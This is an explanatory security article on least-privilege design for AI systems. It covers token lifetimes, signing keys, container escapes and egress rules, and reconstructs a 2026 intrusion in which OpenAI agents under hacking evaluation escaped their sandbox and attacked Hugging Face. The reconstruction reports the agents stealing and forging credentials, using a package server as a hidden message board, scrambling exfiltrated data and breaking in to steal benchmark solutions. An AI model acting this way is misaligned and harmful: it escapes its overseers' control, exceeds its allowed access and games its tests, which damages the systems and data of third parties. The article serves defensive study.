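A thief can use a stolen 24-hour token for up to 96 times as long as a 15-minute one. But with 15-minute tokens, some programs will stop working if the token service fails for ten minutes, because their tokens will expire before they can be renewed. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum of one hour for most tokens, though a company can adjust this limit if it has other protections. By default, SPIRE's certificates last one hour and its tokens five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

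Revoking a token before it expires often doesn't work. Many services check a token's signature themselves without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a token that has been revoked. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that immediate revocation everywhere isn't always possible in such systems. Short lifetimes help because the token soon needs renewing, and the issuer can refuse to renew it.

These figures apply only to a thief who no longer controls the program that uses the token. As with short-lived credentials for calling a model, an intruder who still controls the program can keep renewing its token, so short lifetimes make little difference until the company removes the intruder. Workload identity doesn't prevent this, because a hijacked program usually still runs from the registered image, under the registered account and on the registered machine.

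Automated intruders can also do a lot within a token's lifetime. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 requests to AWS in 141 milliseconds. At that rate, which was measured over a short burst, an intruder could make more than 350,000 requests before a 15-minute token expired. The whole intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts, so expiry can still stop an intruder from using credentials copied early on.

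Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports Microsoft's warning that AI has cut the time attackers need after the first compromise to minutes. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 was faster, gaining administrator rights on two clusters within one second, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. No practical token lifetime is short enough to stop that. The token's permissions determine what the intruder can do in the first minute.

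### Why a signing key is worse to lose

The token service signs each token with a private key, separate from the key that signs the company's models. A thief who steals a token gets one program's access until the token expires, but a thief who steals the token-signing key can create new tokens in the name of any program, for any recipient, at any time.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that this gives an attacker "virtually unfettered access to connected systems". The attack is also harder to notice because forged tokens look legitimate, as Galluzzo explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*. The intruder at Hugging Face found such a key among a cluster's stored secrets and used it to make valid tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

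To stop the forgeries, the company has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one. This also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so every program that uses one needs a new token at once. Replacing keys regularly limits how long an undetected thief can use a stolen one. The NIST draft recommends replacing a key at least every 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, every three months if it serves one customer, and every year if it is kept on an organisation's own premises. SPIRE replaces its signing keys every 24 hours by default.

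The safest place for the key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and doesn't release the key. An intruder who controls the token service can request signatures from the device but can't take the key and use it later. The draft requires these devices for the most sensitive federal systems and some form of hardware protection for moderately sensitive ones. Low-sensitivity systems may keep keys in software, which is faster and easier to scale but makes the keys easier to copy.

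The company should also use different keys for its experimental and production accounts, and production services should reject tokens signed with the experimental key. Otherwise the least protected account can issue credentials for the most sensitive one.

Another arrangement can expose forged tokens. The program sends the recipient only a short reference, which the recipient uses to fetch the token from the service that issued it. That service won't have a forged token on file. But the recipient has to make an extra request, and it can't accept new tokens while the token service is down.

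### The metadata service

On AWS and Google Cloud, a machine can reach a *metadata service* at a network address that works only from the machine itself. A program on the machine can ask this service for details of the machine and a short-lived credential for the machine's role. According to SPIFFE, the program needs no secret of its own to ask, so the company doesn't have to install one with it.

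This convenience becomes a problem when several programs run on one machine, because any of them can normally request the machine's credential. If the training job and the inference service share a machine, its role has to cover what both need. An intruder in the training job can then request that credential and open the customer database, even if the company has written a separate role for each program.

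An outsider can sometimes reach the metadata service without running any code on the machine. Many web servers fetch pages from addresses that users supply, for example to preview a link. If a user supplies the metadata service's address and the server doesn't check it, the server may return the machine's credential. AWS has a newer version of the service that stops most such attacks by requiring the caller to request a session token first. The company has to make this version compulsory on its machines, because otherwise an attacker can still use the old one.

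The company can also block its containers from the metadata service and give each program its own workload identity, which SPIRE can do even for programs on the same machine. However, SPIFFE assumes that a malicious program can't steal its neighbour's credentials after they have been issued. The company is responsible for ensuring this, and whether it holds depends on what separates the programs.

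### Containers and virtual machines

Most companies run AI programs in *containers*. A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts its view of the machine, so the program normally can't see other containers' files or memory. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. An intruder who finds a flaw in the kernel or in the software that manages the containers may be able to escape from one container and take control of the machine.

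A *virtual machine* has its own operating system and runs on simulated hardware. An intruder who takes over its kernel still has to get through the software that simulates the hardware, which usually offers fewer ways in than a full kernel. Virtual machines traditionally take longer to start and use more memory than containers. AWS runs customers' agents in a lighter version it developed, called Firecracker. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes Firecracker as combining the speed of containers with the isolation of full virtual machines. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation in the summer of 2026. It also has its unreleased models try to break out so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

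Using separate physical machines is safer still, and the cost depends mainly on how long the second machine runs. Suppose an accelerator machine rents for $3 an hour and the support model trains for six hours a week. A separate training machine then costs $18 a week, compared with $504 for the inference service's machine, which runs all the time. At those prices, there is little reason to train the model on a machine that holds the customer database's password. A company that owns its accelerators has a harder choice, because separation can leave expensive hardware idle.

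### The NVIDIA container toolkit flaw

Accelerators make containers harder to isolate, because a program inside the container has to use hardware and drivers outside it. On machines with NVIDIA chips, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up that connection. In *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, the security company Wiz described a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container image take full control of the machine it ran on. The toolkit ran a privileged helper program on the machine whenever a container started, and the image could influence this helper.

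The flaw, which scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, was most dangerous at AI cloud services that run several customers' containers on the same accelerators. A customer could upload a malicious image, take over the machine, and read or change other customers' data and models. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results.

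Wiz reported the flaw on May 17, 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. For companies that couldn't upgrade at once, NVIDIA provided a setting to turn off the affected feature. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation as of July 18, according to its assessment in MITRE's record of the flaw.

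The attack arrived inside the container image, so a firewall would not have protected the machine. Wiz therefore advised companies to start with machines that run images from public or untrusted sources, whether or not they were reachable from the internet. In the support assistant, that would include the machine that trains the open-weight model if an engineer had started from a public image.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024. In other research, Wiz used container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that services shared by several customers should add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the repeated escapes support its advice.

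A company usually can't check how an AI provider separates its customers, and tightly restricting roles in the company's own account doesn't help if an intruder takes over the machine that runs its work. Before uploading customer conversations or private weights to a shared AI service, the company should ask whether the provider's other customers can run code on the same machine and, if so, how that code is isolated. Some providers offer machines that only one customer uses, usually at a higher price.

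### Refusing outgoing connections

On an open network, an intruder in the dataset worker can look for other services, fetch attack tools from the internet, receive instructions and send stolen data away. Most of this stops if the network refuses every outgoing connection that the company hasn't specifically allowed. Each of the support assistant's four components needs to reach only its own stores and a few internal services, such as the one that issues tokens. The inference service doesn't need permission to contact customers, because it only answers requests from the web server.

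Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, open-source software that manages them across groups of machines. This Kubernetes rule blocks all outgoing connections from the containers in one section of a cluster, here the one for training:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-outgoing
  namespace: support-training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
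    - Egress
```

The empty braces select every container in the section. The rule blocks all outgoing traffic (`Egress`) because it lists no exceptions. The company therefore has to add rules that let the training job reach its stores. The rule also blocks domain name lookups, which programs often need to find a store. The company should allow lookups of internal names only, to avoid the leak that BeyondTrust found in AgentCore.

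Connections inside the company need checks too. If the customer database accepts only the inference service's certificate, an intruder in the training job can't log in even if a mistake in the network rules lets them connect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April 2026. As a result, the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

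This can take a lot of work in a large organisation. For the drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. That work covered much more than network rules, and the support assistant's company could write its few rules in an afternoon. But it would still have to update them whenever a program needed a new service, and an engineer whose job fails at night may not realise that a blocked connection is the cause.

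### Permitted services as a way around

Even an isolated training job may need software packages, so a company often lets it connect to an internal server that fetches them from the internet. An intruder who takes over that server can use it to cross between the isolated machines and the internet. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server, which Willison (2026) identifies as JFrog Artifactory.

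A company can remove the bridge by keeping approved packages, like those in Intuit's private collection, on a server with no internet connection. The server also needs tight limits on who may add packages. If all four components of the support assistant can both install packages from it and publish to it, an intruder in any one of them can plant a malicious package for the others. The components' total reach then rises from 8 back to 20, as if they shared one machine. Giving the components read-only access closes this route, though compromising the server would still expose all of them. Anthropic's security drive included retiring some shared internal services.

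Some permitted addresses also serve people outside the company. A rule that lets the training job connect to the cloud provider's storage service may let it connect to every customer's storage, including an area that the intruder rents. The intruder can then send data there using their own credentials, which the company's roles don't control. To prevent this, the company has to restrict the connection to storage areas in its own account. The same problem arises with model providers, because all their customers normally use the same address. A gateway that always uses the company's own key can help here too, because the isolated program then can't substitute an intruder's key.

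A network limit can also fail without anyone noticing. Kubernetes accepts the rule above even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce such rules, and it gives no warning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misconfiguration left a partner's test machines connected to the internet without either company knowing, and how Claude models then broke into real organisations' systems.

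Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment and to verify its isolation before every evaluation. The company with the support assistant can do a similar check before each training run. It can start a small program under the training role, on the machine and network the run will use, that tries to reach an outside address, the metadata service and the customer database. If the program reaches any of them, the training run shouldn't start.

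## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Once inside, they got most of their access from permissions that Hugging Face had given its own programs. The incident shows in unusual detail how far an intruder can get with valid credentials. Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and OpenAI published its own in a technical report by the end of August. The two accounts differ on a few points that affect how much it would have helped to grant narrower permissions.

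The models ran as agents, many at once, each working on a task from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the solutions, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its review. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

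### Four and a half days

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems and the rest preparing elsewhere. By noze's daily count, 44% of the actions took place on Saturday, July 11.

According to OpenAI, a Hugging Face worker first exposed its own credentials at 04:38 UTC that Saturday and first ran an agent's command at 16:07. Everywan reports that an agent took control of a whole machine at 19:53. By 22:43, 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command, the agents had administrator rights on several clusters, according to noze. OpenAI puts this last step at around midnight.

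### Five grants that let the agents through

Hugging Face's dataset workers open the datasets that users upload so visitors can preview them. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in the workers' loading code. One flaw revealed files on the worker, including settings that contained passwords and tokens, and the other let a dataset run code.

That code requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service, and Kubernetes then treated the agent as the machine. Kubernetes lets a machine request tokens for the service accounts of programs that run on it. One of those programs was a storage driver, which connects containers to disks. Its tokens lasted 24 hours, and its role allowed it to create workloads (groups of containers) anywhere in the cluster. According to trackr.live, the agent used this permission to start a privileged workload that could read the machine's whole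 disk. It took control of the machine and then spread to others, eleven in total.

The agents also read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys for programs. One object held 136 keys, including the credential of a connector, an internal service that manages access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for several clusters and had mistakenly placed it in a group with unlimited administrator rights.

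| Step | Grant that allowed it | Narrower grant | What an intruder could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Could run code from a dataset, and held credentials for other services | No code from datasets, and a short-lived token for the one dataset it is opening | That dataset and its preview |
| Machine's credentials | Any container could request them from the metadata service | No access to the metadata service from containers | Whatever the worker's own service account covers |
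| Storage driver | Could create workloads anywhere in the cluster, including privileged ones | Permission to manage disks only, and a rule that rejects privileged workloads | The disks that the driver manages |
| Secret object | One read permission covered 136 keys | A separate object for each program, which only that program can read | Secrets of all programs on a machine the intruder controls |
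| Connector credential | Full administrator rights on several clusters | One credential per cluster, limited to the connector's work | The connector's normal functions on one cluster |

The last two columns are estimates, because an agent that faced a narrower limit might have found another route, as the agents did many times that week.

### What the narrower grants would have protected

The fix in the first row of the table does the most to protect the data that the agents were looking for. One agent used a credential from a dataset worker to read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset, according to OpenAI, and another copied a small part of a private dataset. Neither needed administrator rights. The fixes in the table's last four rows alone would have kept the agents out of the other clusters but left some private data open to them.

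A preview service has to read private datasets to show them to their owners, but each worker needs only the dataset it is opening. A separate service could issue each worker a token for that dataset alone, as in the design for the support assistant's customer records.

One failed attempt shows how much the storage driver mattered. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, took over a different worker and also obtained its machine's credentials. These let the agent read information about that machine and its container, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read secrets. The machine's own permissions were therefore fairly narrow, and the agent that got further did so by requesting the storage driver's tokens.

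SecureLayer7, a security company, argues that a rule against privileged workloads would have blocked the storage-driver step and forced the agent to continue with fewer privileges. That is probably right for the route trackr.live describes. OpenAI says the agent entered a privileged workload, but does not say the agent created it. If the workload was already running, a rule that checks only new workloads would not have stopped the agent.

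A newer Kubernetes safeguard would probably not have helped either. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes by default limits which recipients a machine can name when it requests a token. But almost every container has a token for Kubernetes' own control service, so the machine could still name that service. Trackr.live points out that the safeguard also doesn't limit whose token the machine requests.

Encryption on disk, which AWS applies by default in recent versions of its Kubernetes service, did not protect the secret objects, because Kubernetes decrypts them for any identity with permission to read them. Splitting the large object would have limited what one request returned. But an intruder with full control of a machine can also copy secrets from the programs running on it, without making any request that Kubernetes would log.

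OpenAI reports that an agent read the connector's credential with a token from a compromised worker's service account. If the account was the worker's own and not one the agent had borrowed, Hugging Face would have had to remove the worker's permission to read the credential, because restricting the storage driver would not have protected it.

### Other keys in the same cluster

Besides the connector's credential, the agents found a key for Hugging Face's private network among the secrets. The key had a label that gave it the same access as the company's build automation. They used it to connect a machine outside the company and could then reach 181 devices, according to noze. The connection also got them past the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories, and they downloaded four repositories.

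The agents also used the cluster's token-signing key to reach private data. They forged a token and downloaded a 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Removing the connector's administrator rights would not have prevented this if the agents could still read the signing key. trackr.live recommends adding a program that checks the contents of each token before asking the hardware security module to sign it with that key.

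A third credential, for an automated GitHub account, gave write access to code in a small number of internal repositories. It would have let the agents attack Hugging Face's software from inside, and they tried to do so.

### What they reached and what they changed

The scale of the activity was much larger than the known damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the ExploitGym and CyberGym exercises. The table combines that summary with OpenAI's report and noze's account.

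| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents read or reached | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Five datasets | No tampering found |
| Customer records | Operational data about searches on the dataset service | No change reported |
| Dataset service's database | Some of its contents | Nothing |
| Internal credentials | Database passwords, messaging tokens, cloud keys and dozens of keys for outside services | They forged new tokens with the signing key |
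| Source code | Four private repositories | A draft change to one, which Hugging Face never merged |
| Clusters | Secrets and lists of what the clusters contained | They created privileged workloads |
| Public models, datasets, Spaces (hosted apps) and packages | Nothing beyond the five datasets | No tampering found |

The agents did publish their own datasets on the site and used some to pass along commands and stolen data, but Hugging Face's finding concerns other people's public material. The company also checked its container images and packages against their expected fingerprints and found no differences.

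Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of altered packages doesn't mean the agents couldn't alter anything, and that a lack of bulk copying in the logs someone reviewed doesn't mean no data left. The two accounts support this caution. According to noze, network logs rule out bulk extraction, a finding it reports alongside the company's internal database, while OpenAI's list of events includes large-scale copying from Hugging Face's cloud environment on July 13, including the full history of one code repository.

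The companies also describe the agents' control of the clusters differently. Hugging Face reports administrator rights on two clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which it says the agent used to list that cluster's contents, and a privileged workload on another. Later in the same report, however, OpenAI mentions administrative and machine-level access across "multiple" clusters.

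An administrator can change anything in a cluster, while a privileged workload at first gives control only of the machine it runs on. The agents had already shown that they could use control of one machine to gain much wider access, so it made sense for Hugging Face to treat both clusters as compromised. The distinction matters more for judging the connector, because it affects how many clusters the connector's single credential opened.

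### What held

Hugging Face's build pipeline was better protected than its clusters. The GitHub credential let an agent edit a private repository and propose a change. According to trackr.live, a policy on what the pipeline could execute stopped the agent from altering the build scripts. Hugging Face closed the proposal and deleted its branch without merging the change or releasing it to users.

The policy worked because it did not depend on who proposed the change. The agent had a valid credential with write permission, so a check on the credential alone would have let it through. OpenAI says the proposal still triggered an automated workflow that sent a signal out over the network, so the agent got some code to run even though its change never reached production. Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which fits OpenAI's account only if the finding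 describes what remained after the clean-up.

Narrow permissions worked a second time when Kubernetes denied the GPT-5.6 Sol agent access to secrets, and a third time at Modal, a cloud company whose service the agents used as a base. The agents gained full control inside one customer's container, but Modal says they did not break through to its platform.

Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected suspicious activity and connected some of the signals, but they did not raise the alert's priority or page the engineer on call. The most active day was a Saturday, so this failure gave the agents more time to try one permission after another.

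### Hugging Face's repairs

Hugging Face closed the two routes through which a dataset could exploit its workers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on which workloads its clusters accept. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes, any day of the week. Hugging Face has since blocked containers from reaching the metadata service throughout its clusters.

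These changes address the first three rows of the table of grants fairly directly. Replacing credentials deals with the stolen copies of the secrets in the last two rows, but a new connector credential with the old rights would be just as dangerous if stolen, so its permissions have to change too.

Finding all the stolen credentials was difficult because the agents had scrambled much of the data they sent out. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the credentials, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the data. Replacing only those found in the first search would have left the agents able to use the other three-quarters.

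### The credential OpenAI shared

OpenAI had made a similar mistake in its own research environment. By design, many of its research workloads used the same credential for the internal package server. In May, agents in separate training runs began using this credential to leave files for one another on the server. The credential gave them write access, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw. The agents used the files as a message board to share techniques and, later, stolen credentials.

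In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and removed the credential from new workloads, but did not yet recognise how important the message board was. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave messages and another to reach the internet. The shared credential had connected workloads that should have been separate, and removing it was necessary but no longer enough to separate them.

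The agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems. This attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it involved a problem similar to that of the 136 keys. On July 19, the agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including some for its security monitoring tool. That day, agents running a different model also found a signing key that others had stolen on July 13. The key still worked, and they used it to make themselves administrators of the package server.

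An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped establish that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. Risky model code must now run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, and OpenAI is narrowing or removing outgoing connections across its research clusters. The new limits should also prevent a compromised program from changing its own network rules. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

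OpenAI says its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier episode shows that the rule about pausing matters too. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and staff traced this to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Ordinary mistakes or a faster attacker

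Security specialists disagree about what was new, and some see a familiar case of overly broad permissions. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, applies this reading to OpenAI's side, where supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service with network access. Horatau calls this a failure of design and operations and notes that engineers have worked on the problem for more than thirty years. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view of Hugging Face's side and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

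The table of grants supports this reading. After the agents got into a worker, they rarely needed another software flaw. They used credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept, including one that should never have had administrator rights. We can learn little about AI even from the agents' one-second takeover of two clusters, because one credential opened both. According to trackr.live, a person holding that credential would have reached the same place "by lunch".

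On the other reading, speed changes which mistakes a company can tolerate. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, but quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Delinea's *Every credential was a read* argues more precisely that finding the sequence that connects several weaknesses, each of which might look minor in a review, now takes little effort. Delinea sells products for controlling privileged access, but the record of the attack fits its argument.

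On July 11, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every 11 seconds. Suppose the engineer on call responds two hours after the first alert. By then, a human intruder who tries something once a minute would have made 120 attempts, and the agents about 640. If it takes 300 attempts to find that a storage driver can create workloads anywhere, the company would stop the human before that discovery, but not the agents.

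The comparison favors the agents, because an experienced person would skip many of their dead ends. Most of the 17,613 actions failed, and some of the successes repeated what other agents had already done. But failure set the agents back very little. A human intruder who has spent a day on a dead end may move to an easier target, whereas OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task.

The first reading better explains how the agents got so far, and it leads to the repairs in the table. The second matters more for deciding which repairs to make first and how soon. A team with limited time might once have left an obscure permission alone because an outsider would need weeks to find a use for it. The storage driver's right to create workloads looks like such a permission, and the agents used it less than four hours after they first ran a command on a worker.

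## Removing unused permissions and testing the limits

Roles tend to gain permissions after a company sets them up. An engineer learns of a missing permission within hours because a job fails, but an unneeded one can go unnoticed until an intruder uses it. A company therefore has to search for surplus permissions deliberately and test whether its limits on access work.

### Why permissions accumulate

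AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of a guide to running agents, describes one common cause of unused permissions. An agent hits an access error, someone widens its role without checking whether the request was legitimate, and nobody later removes the permission. The same happens with ordinary programs. Suppose the support assistant's engineer gives the training job access to the raw data to find out why some conversations are missing. If nobody removes that access after she solves the problem, the job can still read customers' names a year later.

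Permissions can also become dangerous as other systems change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from allied countries, gives the example of an agent that approves purchases. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker who then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments.

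Whoever removes a permission also risks being blamed if something breaks. In an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." It helps if every identity has an owner who can say which permissions it still needs. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and an explicit purpose.

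### What companies report about their agents

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Illumio's October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed this visibility but could not trace every action.

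Most respondents to an Illumio survey agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But Zorz reports that when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if companies worry about AI's access.

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, found a similar gap in a survey for Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents. Of the respondents, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least-privilege access. According to TechInformed, the survey covered 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Among them, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended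 scope or authorised access. That figure includes the 36% who caught the problem before it caused material harm.

Even a random sample of 202 people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and people who answer a survey about agents may not be typical. Still, the gap between 94% and 33% is too wide to be due to chance.

These surveys record what people believe about their systems, not how many cloud permissions go unused. Measuring that requires comparing an account's policies with its logs, and the result depends on how permissions are counted. A role that holds `bedrock:*` and only calls models has used 100% of its permissions if the wildcard counts as one, but a tiny share if every Bedrock action counts separately. A company can track its own percentage over time, but can't easily compare it with a vendor's published figure.

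### From a log to a narrower policy

Companies usually trim a role in four steps:

1. Record every request the role makes for a fixed period, often 90 days.
2. Generate a new policy that allows only the actions and resources in the log.
3. Run the new policy in report-only mode. The platform still applies the old policy, but it logs each request that the new one would refuse.
4. Look into those refusals, correct the policy and enforce it.

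On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer can generate a policy from CloudTrail logs. Because the logs don't record role-passing separately, someone has to add `iam:PassRole` by hand, or an engineer's next training job will fail. CloudTrail also leaves out reads of individual stored files unless the company turns on logging for them.

Where a platform has no report-only mode, the company can check a draft policy against logged requests, but these have to come from after the original 90 days. The company built the policy to allow every request from those 90 days, so checking against them would find no refusals.

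A permissions boundary can then stop the role's permissions from widening again. AWS recommends one for every agent's role because the boundary still applies if somebody later adds permissions to the role's policy.

### The job that runs twice a year

The support assistant's dataset worker starts with eight permissions, which let it list, read, write and delete files in both the raw-data and prepared-data stores. In the 90 days from September 1 to November 29, it uses only four of them, to list and read raw data and to list and write prepared data. The generated policy allows only those four. During two weeks in report-only mode, the policy would have refused none of the worker's requests, and the company enforces it on December 14.

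On January 2 and July 2, however, the same program is supposed to delete customer conversations more than two years old, as the company's privacy policy promises. When it tries on January 2, the platform blocks the deletion.

The company was slightly unlucky. If a job runs every T days and the company starts its log on a random day, a log of W days misses the job with probability

1 − W / T

as long as W is shorter than T.

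| The job runs | Chance that a 90-day log misses it | Chance after two further weeks in report-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 1% | 0% |
| Every six months | 51% | 43% |
| Every year | 75% | 72% |

A log that covers a whole year would catch all three, but it would also preserve every permission used only for a one-off experiment. It is better to keep a short log and a calendar of rare jobs.

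| Rare job | When | Role | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old conversations | January 2 and July 2 | Deletion | List and delete raw data |
| Upgrade the release pipeline | Every quarter | Upgrade, for that day only | Change the pipeline's programs |
| Test the backups | Every March | Restore | Read backups, write to an empty store |
| Replace the model-signing key | Every September | Key administration | Create a key and retire the old one |

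Before enforcing a new policy, the company compares it with the calendar of scheduled jobs. It can also run each job on test files while the policy is still in report-only mode.

The calendar shows that, twice a year, the worker's program needs permission to delete raw data. Instead of giving that permission back to the nightly worker, the company should give the deletion job its own role and let only the job's schedule start the job. An intruder in the nightly worker then can't erase customers' conversations, which the old policy allowed.

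### The emergency role

A calendar doesn't cover jobs that everybody has forgotten, so the company also needs a way to restore access quickly. January 2, 2027 is a Saturday. If the deletion job isn't on the calendar and can't wait until Monday, the engineer on call can use an emergency role:

1. She signs in with a second proof of identity and types a reason.
2. The platform gives her the role for one hour and immediately pages a colleague.
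3. She deletes the old conversations, and the platform logs each action in a store that the role can't change.
4. On Monday, the dataset worker's owner reads the log, adds the job to the calendar and creates the deletion role.

The role should be broad enough to handle unforeseen problems, but it doesn't need every permission. It must not be able to turn off logging or extend its own one-hour limit. It also doesn't need access to the model-signing key, because the engineer on call can already restore an earlier approved model without the key.

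An intruder who takes over an on-call engineer's account can also use the emergency role. The access graph therefore needs an edge to that role from everyone on the rota, and paging a colleague when the role is used matters as much as the time limit. The company should rehearse the procedure occasionally, since a role that nobody has tried in two years may not work. If engineers need the emergency role every week, their ordinary roles are too narrow.

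The same approach suits agents that occasionally need more access. Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's identity stable and limiting how long the extra permissions last, and advises against creating a new identity for every task. AWS recommends setting agent sessions to last 15 to 60 minutes and automatically removing the extra access when the operation ends.

### Why some logs produce bad policies

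A policy generator treats everything a component did as something it needed to do. Suppose an intruder had controlled the dataset worker since August and copied files from the prepared-data store every week. The worker's job only requires listing and writing files there, but the log would also contain the intruder's reads. The generated policy would therefore permit reading, and the worker would keep that permission when unused ones were removed.

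Reading the log may not reveal the problem. In the purchasing example from ASD's ACSC, the log entries look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity. Shared accounts make the problem worse, because a generator then combines the needs of everyone who uses the account. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, which is based on 228 online survey responses from January 2026, most organisations can't clearly separate agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents and other programs, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. A Palo Alto Networks report, covered in Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026), also suggests that many companies couldn't check such a log properly.

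An agent can have the same effect without any intruder. Many of the models that Yang and colleagues tested habitually picked stronger tools than they needed. If an agent does this, a policy generated from its activity will keep the permissions for those tools and may remove those for safer tools.

The company therefore needs a second list, written from the design and not from the log. If D is the set of permissions that the design justifies, L the set in the log and C the set that the calendar's jobs need, the new policy for the role is

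N = D ∩ (L ∪ C)

The company should investigate permissions in L but not in D, because they point to an intruder, a careless agent or undocumented work. Permissions in D but in neither L nor C are candidates for removal. If a component may already be compromised, the company should rebuild it from a clean image and start a new log.

Writing D takes a few minutes for the dataset worker but may be impossible for a general-purpose agent. In that case, it is better to set permissions for each task, as Progent and MiniScope do.

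### Testing what each component can reach

A written policy doesn't cover everything a component can do. The machine's metadata service may hand out a second credential, or an old password may remain in a cache. ASD’s ACSC also warns of systems that check permissions only at start-up, so a program can go on using access that the company has since withdrawn. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test that starts from each component with its real credentials:

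1. Start a test program under the component's role, from the same container image and on the same machine and network.
2. Try to list, read and write every store, using marked test files so that no real data changes.
3. Search for other credentials, including in environment variables and the metadata service, and repeat the attempts with each one.
4. Leave a harmless file for the next component that would write a line to a log if anything executed it. If the line appears, the content path is open, and the test continues from that component.
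5. Count the component-store pairs and compare the total with the calculated reach.

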